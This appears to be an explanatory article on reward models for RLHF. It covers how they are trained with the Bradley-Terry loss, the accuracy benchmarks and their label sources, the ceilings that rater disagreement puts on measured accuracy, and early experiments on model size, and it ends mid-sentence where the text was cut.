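# Reward model size and the accuracy of human preference prediction

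## What reward models are and how their accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained to give higher scores to the language model answers that people prefer. Developers use one when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. A unit test can check a computer program and an answer key can check a sum, but neither can show which of two condolence letters is better. People can still choose the letter they prefer, and a reward model learns from many such choices to predict new ones.

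A reward model has two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the reward, except that developers have to train the reward model on human choices. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score, without any further training.

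Reward models range from under a billion parameters (the adjustable weights in the network) to several hundred billion. Larger models take more compute to train and run, and RLHF runs the reward model on every answer it samples. So it matters how much accuracy the extra parameters add, and at what size the gains become small.

### From a language model to a score

Developers seldom train a reward model from nothing. They start from a pretrained language model, called the backbone, which reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a long list of numbers at each token, the hidden state. When the model writes text, a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer swaps that layer for a much smaller one, the score head. In the notation of Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model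 a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the head is a single list of weights **u**, as long as the hidden state **h**, and the score of answer *y* to prompt *x* is their inner product:

r(x, y) = **u** · **h**(x, y)

The hidden state usually comes from the last token, by which point the backbone has processed the whole prompt and answer. A model that outputs one number per answer this way is called a scalar reward model. A generative reward model instead keeps the ability to generate text and uses it to give a verdict, often after written reasoning.

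The training data consist of preference pairs: one prompt with two answers, one of them marked as preferred. No rater ever supplies the "true" score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring answer A to answer B the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

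Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that a rater picks A. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 whichever answer the rater chose.

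Training adjusts the head and the backbone to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each pair raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's score in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which was 0.31 in the first case above and 0.69 in the second. The pairs a model gets wrong therefore affect training most, and mislabeled pairs are often among them.

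The predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and shows that adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no probability. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 therefore give the same probability as 1.2 and 0.4. According to Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, even the size of the difference doesn't matter for picking the better answer, as long as the scores put the answers in the right order.

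### Pairwise accuracy and best-of-four

Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs (those not used in training) in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It depends only on the order of the two scores. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

Accuracy does not reflect how confident the model is. A pair that the model orders correctly by 0.01 points counts the same as one it orders correctly by 5 points, so a larger model can reach a lower loss by assigning better probabilities while its accuracy stays the same.

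Some benchmarks use a harder format. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the model passes only if it gives the right one the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of these prompts. An accuracy of 70% is harder to reach on this test than on pairs, because a model that scored the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would pass only 73% of the prompts. One of the six domains, Ties, has several right answers per prompt and its own scoring rule.

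Accuracy is also a stand-in for what developers want, a good language model at the end of training, but how well it predicts that is disputed. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to train nine copies of one language model, then collected 12,190 human votes on the results. Of the measures they tried on human preference data, accuracy best predicted those votes. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that a more accurate reward model does not always train a better language model. Their reward models that reasoned before judging stories were more accurate on a fixed test than ones that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, training with the ones that answered immediately produced the better story-writing model, as judged by another learned model rather than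 by people.

### Who or what made the labels

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on where the benchmark's labels came from. In a subjective benchmark, the labels record which response people or an AI judge preferred, and there is no fixed right answer. In a correctness benchmark, the preferred response is correct according to an external check.

PPE Preference, one half of the Preference Proxy Evaluations that Frick and colleagues released, is the most direct record of which answers people like. Its 16,038 pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote. The votes come from 6,120 people and cover 20 models. Each label is a single vote by the person who wrote the prompt. The accuracy calculation leaves out ties, and Frick and colleagues deliberately did not use experts or AI judges to correct the votes.

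For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 trained raters in the United States. At least three of them rated each answer, with two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. At first the raters agreed poorly on helpfulness, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.465 (0 is chance-level agreement, 1 is perfect). Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of contested ratings raised it to 0.791, but about half of all annotations were discarded. For a companion dataset, raters chose directly between the two answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report a kappa of 0.489 for the raw choices and 0.878 after they dropped outlying votes and pairs without a clear winner. That left 7,118 pairs, of which only 352 are used for validation. These labels record human preference only where people more or less agreed, so they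 should be easier for a reward model to predict than single votes from the Arena.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a reward model agrees with GPT-4 rather than with people. The researchers had GPT-4 score answers to real users' prompts on a five-point scale and used the differences in score to create more than 18,000 pairs. Three people checked a sample of 200 and agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

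The correctness benchmarks mostly start from questions with known answers. For PPE Correctness, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. They then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs, all hard. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues chose objective labels because crowd workers who are short of time tend to favour the longer or more plausible answer when a question is too hard for them.

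*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether writing style misleads reward models. It pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and writes each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Each version of the correct answer is compared with each version of the wrong one, which gives nine combinations. "Hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

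The first version of *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) has 2,985 pairs, all with labels that people verified. They include correct code against buggy code, refusals of dangerous requests against compliance, and chat answers from a strong model against answers from a weak one. A separate section, Prior Sets, holds about 17,000 pairs from older human preference data, and many published scores exclude it. The 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are labelled differently in each domain. Two AI judges must agree on factual accuracy, small programs check precise instructions, and mathematics labels come from majority voting plus a manual check.

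Strictly speaking, then, only PPE Preference, the HelpSteer2 data and the Prior Sets of RewardBench 1 measure human preference.

### Sampling error

A benchmark contains a sample of the possible preference pairs, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items as √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and 0.4 with 16,000. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so for a score of 70% on 1,000 pairs it runs from about 67% to 73%.

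Pairs drawn from the same prompt are often not independent, because a reward model tends to rank them all correctly or all incorrectly. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence. The table below therefore takes the cautious approach of counting prompts rather than pairs wherever a benchmark draws several pairs from each prompt.

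| Test set | Source of the labels | Items | Standard error at 70% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | One visitor's vote per pair | 16,038 | 0.4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, validation part | Three to five trained raters per pair | 352 | 2.4 |
| RMB | GPT-4 scores, 200 pairs checked by people | 3,197 | 0.8 |
| PPE Correctness | Known answers and automatic tests | 2,555 | 0.9 |
| RewardBench 1, without Prior Sets | Constructed pairs that people verified | 2,985 | 0.8 |
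| RewardBench 2 | A different check in each domain | 1,865 | 1.1 |
| RM-Bench | Known answers, unit tests and human checks | 1,327 | 1.3 |
| JudgeBench | Known answers and automatic tests | 350 | 2.4 |

The measured difference in accuracy between two models includes the error in both measurements. With separate samples of 1,000 pairs each, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item on the same test, which removes the error they share. If their item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reports that with a few thousand items, a 2-point gap between two models is often within the noise.

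This matters for research on size, where the natural unit is points per doubling, the percentage points of accuracy gained each time the parameter count doubles. A gain of one point per doubling would be hard to detect between two neighbouring sizes with 1,000 test pairs, but would show up with 16,000. The formula covers only the variation that comes from the choice of test items. Training the same model again with a different random seed also shifts the score.

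### Why a curve of accuracy against size may flatten

If accuracy rises up to 8 billion parameters and then stays near 70%, there are at least four possible explanations, and the curve alone is not enough to distinguish them.

The models may lack the capacity to tell a sound proof from one with a subtle error. That takes mathematical skill, and if no backbone in the tested range has it, adding parameters within that range will not help much. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the related idea that if a model cannot reliably answer a question, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many strong models of 2024, including GPT-4o, did little better than guessing on JudgeBench. If capacity is the limit, a much stronger backbone should score higher with the same training data and test.

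A reward model's score may also be limited by noisy test labels, which differ from what most raters would choose because a rater was careless or had different taste. No reward model can reliably predict such labels, so every test set has an accuracy ceiling, the highest score any predictor could reach, which depends on how often raters agree. Lambert and colleagues cite ceilings of 60 to 70% for older human preference test sets. A model that scores 70% on such a test may already have reached the ceiling. Collecting more votes on each test pair would then raise its score without retraining.

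Poor training data can limit the accuracy of a reward model of any size. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter backbone on several datasets and tested each resulting model on RewardBench 1. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, the one trained on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, scored 73.9%, and the one trained on the first HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer, scored 66.1%. Label noise may explain some of these differences, but not all of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, compared with under 4% in the first HelpSteer, even though training on HelpSteer produced the lower score.

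Random errors in training labels partly cancel out, so they do less harm than one might expect. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising half of the training labels lowered a model's RewardBench average from 84.3% to 75.7%, still far above chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which noise changed a third of 300,000 labels. The predicted scaling trend still held, but the fit was looser, which the paper tentatively attributes to needing more comparisons. Consistent biases do not cancel out, so if raters regularly favour long answers, a model trained on more of their labels will only learn that bias better. Random errors in a test set cap the score a model can reach, however much training data it has.

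Finally, there may be a mismatch between what the model learns and what the benchmark measures. The clearest sign is a score below chance. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that a leading reward model of 2024 scored only 46.6% on RM-Bench when style favoured the wrong answer, where random guessing would have scored 50%. The model was following style, which its training had presumably rewarded. Frick and colleagues likewise note that correctness and human preference do not necessarily align. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that improvements on RewardBench 1 from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently carry over to newer benchmarks. Because of such mismatches, accuracy within the same family of models can rise with size on one benchmark and stay flat on another.

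## Theory: how disagreement among raters limits measured accuracy

Suppose that 70% of people would prefer the first of two condolence letters, and that a test set records the choice of one person, picked at random. A reward model that scores the first letter higher has a 70% chance of matching the recorded choice. No model can do better on this pair, because the letters contain no information about which person was asked. A test set's accuracy ceiling is the average of these limits over all its pairs.

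Researchers seldom know how raters would split on a given pair of answers, because most pairs get a single vote. They often do know how much raters agree, since they can have two people judge a sample of pairs and count how often they choose the same answer. The agreement rate narrows the ceiling on measured accuracy to a range, but not to an exact value.

### From agreement to a range of ceilings

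For each pair, let p be the share of raters who choose the more popular answer, so that p lies between 0.5 and 1. The best possible predictor always picks the popular answer and matches a single rater's label with probability p. Its accuracy is the ceiling, where E stands for the average over all pairs:

C = E[p]

Two raters agree if both choose the popular answer, which has probability p², or if both choose the other one, which has probability (1 − p)². Rater agreement is therefore:

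A = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

The two quantities are easier to compare in terms of the majority's lead, m = 2p − 1. The lead is 0 when raters split evenly, 0.4 when they split 70 to 30, and 1 when they are unanimous. Substituting it gives:

C = (1 + E[m]) / 2 and A = (1 + E[m²]) / 2

Since m is never more than 1, m² is never more than m, so C is at least A. The average of a set of squares is also never less than the square of the average, so E[m] is at most the square root of E[m²], which equals 2A − 1. Together:

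A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The ceiling is at the bottom of this range when m is always 0 or 1, meaning that raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. It is at the top when m is the same for every pair. For example, agreement is 73% if raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. The best predictor is then right on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, so its accuracy is also 73%. If raters instead split about 84 to 16 on every pair, agreement is still 73%, but the best predictor's accuracy is 83.9%.

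If raters agree 63% of the time, the ceiling on measured accuracy is between 63% and 75.5%. If they agree 77% of the time, it is between 77% and 86.7%. These ranges are wide enough that a reward model that scores 74% on labels with 73% agreement could be at its ceiling or ten points below it.

The derivation assumes that raters are interchangeable draws from one population, that they choose independently, and that they always choose one of the two answers. It also assumes that the model's input does not identify the rater. Real data violate each of these assumptions to some extent.

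### Why agreement is not the ceiling

Many researchers have treated A itself as the limit. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The classifier came close to the level of agreement in three of the datasets, and a gap remained in three others. Mediocre classifiers would produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for a limit.

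*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses a simulation to show the hypothesis failing in a very simple case. Two artificial annotators labelled items as 0 or 1, with probabilities that depended on a single number attached to each item. A logistic regression was trained on 1,000 of their labels, half from each annotator, and then predicted labels for 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35. If the labels are evenly balanced, these kappas equal raw agreement of 58% and 67.5%. The formula above puts the ceiling for 58% agreement between 58% and 70%, so the model's 67.5% is above the annotators' own agreement but within that range.

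The model scored higher than the annotators' agreement because it always picked the likelier label, whereas each annotator sometimes picked the less likely one. Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds and made them more consistent, and the model still scored higher under a wide range of conditions. It scored lower when the annotators relied heavily on information that the model did not have. Agreement and model performance also rose and fell together, which may be why people treat agreement as the limit on performance.

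*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also reports a reward model that agreed with raters slightly more often than they agreed with each other. OpenAI's raters compared machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. On summaries sampled from a single model, two raters agreed 68.6% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a rater 70.8% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the difference could be chance. The majority vote of at least about three raters matched a further rater 74.4% of the time, so the reward model had not reached the ceiling either.

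A score above A means that the model predicts a rater's choice better than another rater's choice does. This doesn't show that the model judges summaries better than people do. Raters who state their own preferences aren't trying to guess what others will say, and they might predict others' choices better if asked to.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) assumes that each item has a true label that nobody observes. It proves that, with many raters, the average rater matches this label at most about √A of the time, where A is the rate at which two raters agree. At 73% agreement, the limit is 85.4%, and a model would have to match the raters' combined label more often than that before anyone could call it better than the average rater. With only three raters, the safe threshold rises to 90.6%, because the bound counts each rater as agreeing with themselves.

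The proof needs two conditions. First, one rater being right must not make another less likely to be right. Second, when the combined label is wrong, the model must be more likely to give the true label than to repeat the error. The second condition is doubtful for reward models, because they learn their raters' consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers. When the question is purely a matter of taste, it is also unclear what the true label would be, other than the majority's choice.

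### How noise shrinks gains

Disagreement lowers the ceiling, but it also makes improvements below the ceiling look smaller. Suppose that every pair has the same p, called q here, and that a model picks the popular answer in a share a of the pairs. When it picks the popular answer it matches the label with probability q, and when it picks the other it matches with probability 1 − q. Its measured accuracy is:

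aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + a(2q − 1)

With q = 0.84, a model that matches the majority on 80% of pairs scores 70.4%, and one that matches it on 90% scores 77.2%, so a real gain of 10 points shows up as 6.8. With q = 0.65, the same gain would show up as only 3 points. Sampling error does not shrink with the measured gain, so detecting the gain would take at least five times as many test pairs as at q = 0.84.

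The formula is linear in a, so constant noise makes the curve of accuracy against model size shallower, but it does not by itself flatten a rising curve until the model matches the majority on nearly every pair. If a family of models plateaus at 70% on a test where q is 0.84, for example, the models match the majority on only 79% of pairs, so something other than noise in the test labels must be limiting their accuracy.

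In real data p varies from pair to pair, which weakens the argument somewhat. When a model gets better at predicting the majority's choice, measured accuracy rises by nine-tenths of the improvement on pairs that split 95 to 5, but by only a tenth on pairs that split 55 to 45. If small models already get the obvious pairs right, and larger models improve mainly on subtle pairs that also divide the raters, measured accuracy can level off while the models keep improving. An argument from the distance to the ceiling is therefore reliable only if researchers know how disagreement is distributed across the pairs.

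### How often raters agree

Published rates of agreement between raters on preference pairs mostly fall between 60% and 80%. The table gives the ceiling on measured accuracy only where both raters came from the same group.

| Source | Who was compared | Agreement (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters, Reddit summaries in the training data | 72 | 72–83 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers, Reddit summaries | 73 | 73–84 |
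| Stiennon and colleagues | A rater and a researcher, Reddit summaries | 77 | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two raters, summaries of news articles | 66.9 | 67–79 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) | Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6 | 73–84 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters who supplied none | 77.3 | 77–87 |
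| Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | An Anthropic researcher and a crowdworker | about 63 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Student raters, helpfulness | 70 | 70–82 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Student raters, harmlessness | 86 | 86–92 |
| Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore* | Two travel experts, holiday itineraries | 71.7 | 72–83 |

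The 63% figure from Bai and colleagues measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's staff on about 320 test pairs. Researchers often cite it as the noise level of Anthropic's data, but crowdworkers may agree with one another more than they agree with the staff. In that case, the ceiling for predicting crowdworkers is higher than the 63 to 75.5% that the formula would give. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since their reward models scored several points lower on it than on the full test set. They had not filtered crowdworkers by agreement, and instead checked the quality of the crowdworkers' writing.

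No such calculation is possible from the PPE Preference votes alone. They come from Chatbot Arena, where each visitor votes on their own conversation, so there is no second visitor's vote to compare. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that visitors' votes agree well with those of experts. But this is again a comparison between two groups, because the experts did not write the prompts and have to guess what the visitors wanted. The ceiling of PPE Preference is therefore uncertain, even though its sampling error is very small.

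Agreement also depends on how similar the two answers are. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on two varied samples from the same trained model, and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person. An agreement rate measured on one kind of pair therefore can't be used as the accuracy ceiling for another. Raters agreed with researchers more often than researchers agreed with each other, probably because the samples were small. The rate of agreement among researchers has a standard error of 4 points.

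Raters who talk to each other are no longer independent. The same researchers reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had discussed. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after a discussion phase. People can settle many of their differences through discussion, but the resulting agreement does not indicate how well a model could predict the vote of someone who judged alone.

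Measured agreement also depends on how ties are handled. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, and Bai and colleagues kept only pairs where the crowdworker expressed more than the weakest available preference. Both choices remove close calls and so raise agreement on the remaining pairs. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, let its four raters per pair declare a tie. Its raters were graduates who had passed a qualifying test, yet the agreement between one rater and the rest ranged from 59.5 to 74.3% depending on the kind of task. With three possible verdicts, two raters who choose at random agree a third of the time instead of half, so the formula does not apply to these percentages.

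Raters are also not fully interchangeable. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. About 3 points of accuracy thus came from learning the habits of particular people, so the maximum accuracy a model can reach is somewhat higher when the same people label the training and test sets.

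### Collecting more votes on the same pairs

The most direct test of whether noise limits a score is to have more people judge each test pair and use the majority's choice as the label. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, the majority of three raters will pick the more popular answer 93% of the time. A model that scored 70.4% against single votes would then score 75.9% against the majority labels. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar effect when they took the most common choice of three raters, which raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

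Relabelling each pair with three votes does not raise the accuracy ceiling when disagreement is concentrated in pairs that divide raters evenly, because the majority label for such a pair is still arbitrary. The model's score also stays the same, so an unchanged score after relabelling does not prove that the model lacks capacity.

Two or three votes per pair are not enough to tell which pattern holds, because the average chance that three raters are unanimous is always (3A − 1)/2, which depends on the spread of p only through A. Four votes provide new information. At 73% agreement, four raters would split two against two on 20% of pairs if the disagreement came from toss-ups, but on only 11% if it were spread evenly across pairs.

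Stiennon and colleagues' panel allows a similar rough check. Individual raters agreed with each other 68.6% of the time. At that rate, one rater should match the majority of three others 74.4% of the time if p is the same for every pair, and 68.6% if every contested pair is a toss-up. The measured figure was 74.4%, which suggests evenly spread disagreement and a ceiling near 80%. However, the standard error was 2 points and panel sizes varied, so the truth could easily lie between the two cases.

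### Testing on pairs where raters agree

Another approach, which requires no new votes, is to measure accuracy only on pairs where the raters were unanimous. If a larger model is no better than a smaller one on those pairs, noise in the test labels is a less likely explanation for the flat curve. However, unanimity among three raters does not remove all the noise. At 73% agreement, three raters are unanimous on 59.5% of pairs. In the toss-up pattern, nearly a quarter of those pairs are toss-ups on which the raters agreed by chance, and a perfect predictor would score only 89% on the subset. If disagreement were spread evenly across pairs, it would score 99%.

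Zhou and colleagues checked the AI judges behind their benchmark on a subset of pairs where the human raters were unanimous. The judges disagreed with the raters on 2% to 24% of these pairs, depending on the judge, the method and the kind of pair. Chance agreement among the raters could explain some of the 24%, but could hardly explain all of it, because the method of judging made a large difference on the same labels.

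In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human scores on all 500 items, and 0.11 on the 65% with the most disagreement among raters. Language models from 1 to 70 billion parameters also matched human scores less well on these contested items. Part of the drop would be expected from any model, because average human scores on contested items tend to be close together, which leaves less of a ranking to predict.

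The strength of a single rater's preference can substitute for several votes. For the language model Llama 2, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had raters mark how much better the chosen answer was. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on about 81% of the pairs where raters called one answer significantly better. Accuracy fell to about 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% for "negligibly better" or unsure. The average over all pairs was 63%, which doesn't show that the model is fairly reliable on clear cases.

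This decline could come from noisy labels, harder comparisons, or both. People who barely prefer an answer might well choose differently on another day. Answers that raters consider nearly equal are also more alike, and telling them apart takes more skill, so a reward model of limited ability would show the same decline even with perfectly clean labels. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a second rater's choices on the same pairs. If the second rater matched the first on 95% of the "significantly better" pairs, the model's 81% accuracy on them would mostly reflect its own shortcomings. If the second rater matched the first on about half of the "negligibly better" pairs, no reward model could do much better than 55% on those.

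### Calibration

Another test of a reward model is whether it is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to raters' choices match how often raters make those choices. Among pairs where a calibrated model gives one answer a 70% chance of being chosen, raters choose that answer 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and that those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

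If a calibrated model's average confidence is 70%, the highest achievable accuracy can still be above 70%, because the model's uncertainty reflects its own limitations as well as disagreement among raters. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and no noise, and a model gives every item a probability of 50%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities imply that no model can beat chance, when the true ceiling is 100%.

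When a model gives a response about a 60% chance of being preferred, votes from several raters can show whether the uncertainty reflects disagreement among raters or a limitation of the model. Researchers can collect the pairs with predictions near 60% and look at how people split on each one. If most of these pairs divide raters roughly 60 to 40, the model has little left to learn about them. If raters are almost unanimous on each pair but favour the model's choice on only six pairs out of ten, the model is missing something that people can see.

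Datasets with several votes per pair also allow training on vote shares instead of a single winner. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that raters or AI judges split on a substantial fraction of the pairs in four such datasets. A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split only by moving the two scores closer together. A 60-to-40 vote corresponds to a score difference of 0.41, and a 95-to-5 vote to a difference of 2.94. A small difference can therefore mean either that everyone finds the answers about equal or that people hold strong and opposite views.

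Fang and colleagues show that predicting a variance for each answer does not resolve this from preference pairs alone, because multiplying every average score and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They add coarse labels that place each answer above or below two fixed levels of quality. The distinction does not affect pairwise accuracy, since both cases have the same p and the same ceiling.

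### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

When each pair has several votes, using the majority's share as an estimate of p and averaging over pairs gives too high a ceiling. Three votes on a perfect toss-up split 3–0 a quarter of the time and 2–1 otherwise, so the average majority share is 75%, although no predictor can exceed 50%. With two or three votes per pair, the expected value of this estimate is always (1 + A)/2. At 73% agreement that is 86.5%, which is above 83.9%, the highest ceiling compatible with that agreement.

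Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied how much estimates of this accuracy ceiling depend on the method, using short texts labelled by emotion, with an average of 3.4 annotators per text. Inoshita compared the simple estimate with two that correct for the small number of votes, one of which uses label patterns from the whole dataset. With seven emotion classes, the estimated ceiling ranged from about 61 to 74%. The share of a classifier's errors attributed to disagreement ranged from 38 to 103% depending on the estimator, although a share above 100% is impossible.

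Inoshita therefore recommends reporting a range and making only claims that hold at its cautious end. The claim that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable held at that end. The study also splits each text's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and one to score the classifier, because using the same votes for both can make a model look superhuman. The study's labels are not preference pairs. Preference pairs pose a simpler problem because they have only two possible answers, but they have the same shortage of votes.

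Qu and colleagues' study of holiday itineraries uses a single assumption to get a precise figure from an agreement rate that would otherwise give only a range. Three experts judged each of 1,468 pairs, and two experts agreed 71.7% of the time. The study assumes that every expert gives the true verdict with the same probability and otherwise picks one of two wrong verdicts at random. Under that assumption, the probability of a true verdict is 83.9%. This is near the top of the possible range because the study assumes the even pattern of disagreement, with a third option added.

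The study then applies the compression formula in reverse to correct measured accuracy for label noise. Its scoring rule, which has 13 adjustable weights, matched the experts on 60.3% of test pairs, and the correction raises this to 68.9%. But the correction assumes each label came from one expert, when the test labels were majority votes of three. Applying the same noise model to a three-vote majority gives about 62%, so most of the apparent effect of noise disappears and more of the errors are due to the scoring rule itself.

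## Experiments on model size with laboratories' own human labels, 2020 to 2024

The simplest way to measure the effect of size is to train reward models of several sizes on the same preference pairs and test them on the same held-out pairs. Between 2020 and 2024, five projects at AI companies did roughly this with choices collected from their own raters. All five found that larger models were more accurate, but the gain per doubling of parameter count ranged from 0.4 to about 2.5 percentage points.

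### Summaries and web answers at OpenAI, 2020 and 2021

Stiennon and colleagues made the first measurement in their summarization project. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 choices between two short summaries of a Reddit post. Each reward model started from a language model already trained to write such summaries. On held-out choices, accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size and by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the training data. The sizes span 6.3 doublings, which implies a gain of about 11 points from the smallest model to the largest. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy about as much as tripling the data.

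Three further tests compared only the 1.3-billion and 6.7-billion models, which are 2.4 doublings apart. On summaries of news articles, which the reward models had not been trained on, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.5%, or 1.7 points per doubling. In another test, raters made small edits to improve summaries. The smaller model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time and the larger one 82.8%, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it.

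In the third test, the correct answer was known in advance because the researchers introduced the error themselves. They swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it described the wrong person doing something, and checked whether the reward model preferred the original. The smaller model did so 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%, which means the larger model made 60% fewer errors.

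Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated the experiment on OpenAI's published summary data with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size on 92,858 pairs with four random seeds, and accuracy again rose with size. OpenAI had searched for good training settings, whereas Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout, so the trend doesn't depend on tuning each size separately. The test pairs came from 241 combinations of summary sources, compared with 47 in the training data, so the larger models were also better at judging unfamiliar kinds of pairs.

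Accuracy rose with model size at a very different rate in OpenAI's next project. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, mainly with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. Raters compared two answers to the same question, and most questions came from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and set aside another 5,500 for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of parameters raised it by only about 0.4. At those rates, matching the gain from doubling the data would take a model about 23 times larger.

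Nakano and colleagues describe the trend with model size as noisier than the one with data, which is unsurprising for such a small effect. A slope of 0.4 points per doubling implies a gain of 1.6 points between 760 million and 13 billion parameters. With 5,500 test comparisons, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on how much their errors overlap. Given sampling error, the slope over the whole range of sizes could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, far below the 1.8 for summaries.

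### Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2022

Bai and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, with seven reward models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For a separate dataset, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. All seven models had already gone through preference pretraining on comparison pairs from websites such as Reddit.

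The helpfulness data gave the more regular trend. It contained about 96,000 comparisons, 5% of which were for testing, and accuracy roughly followed this formula:

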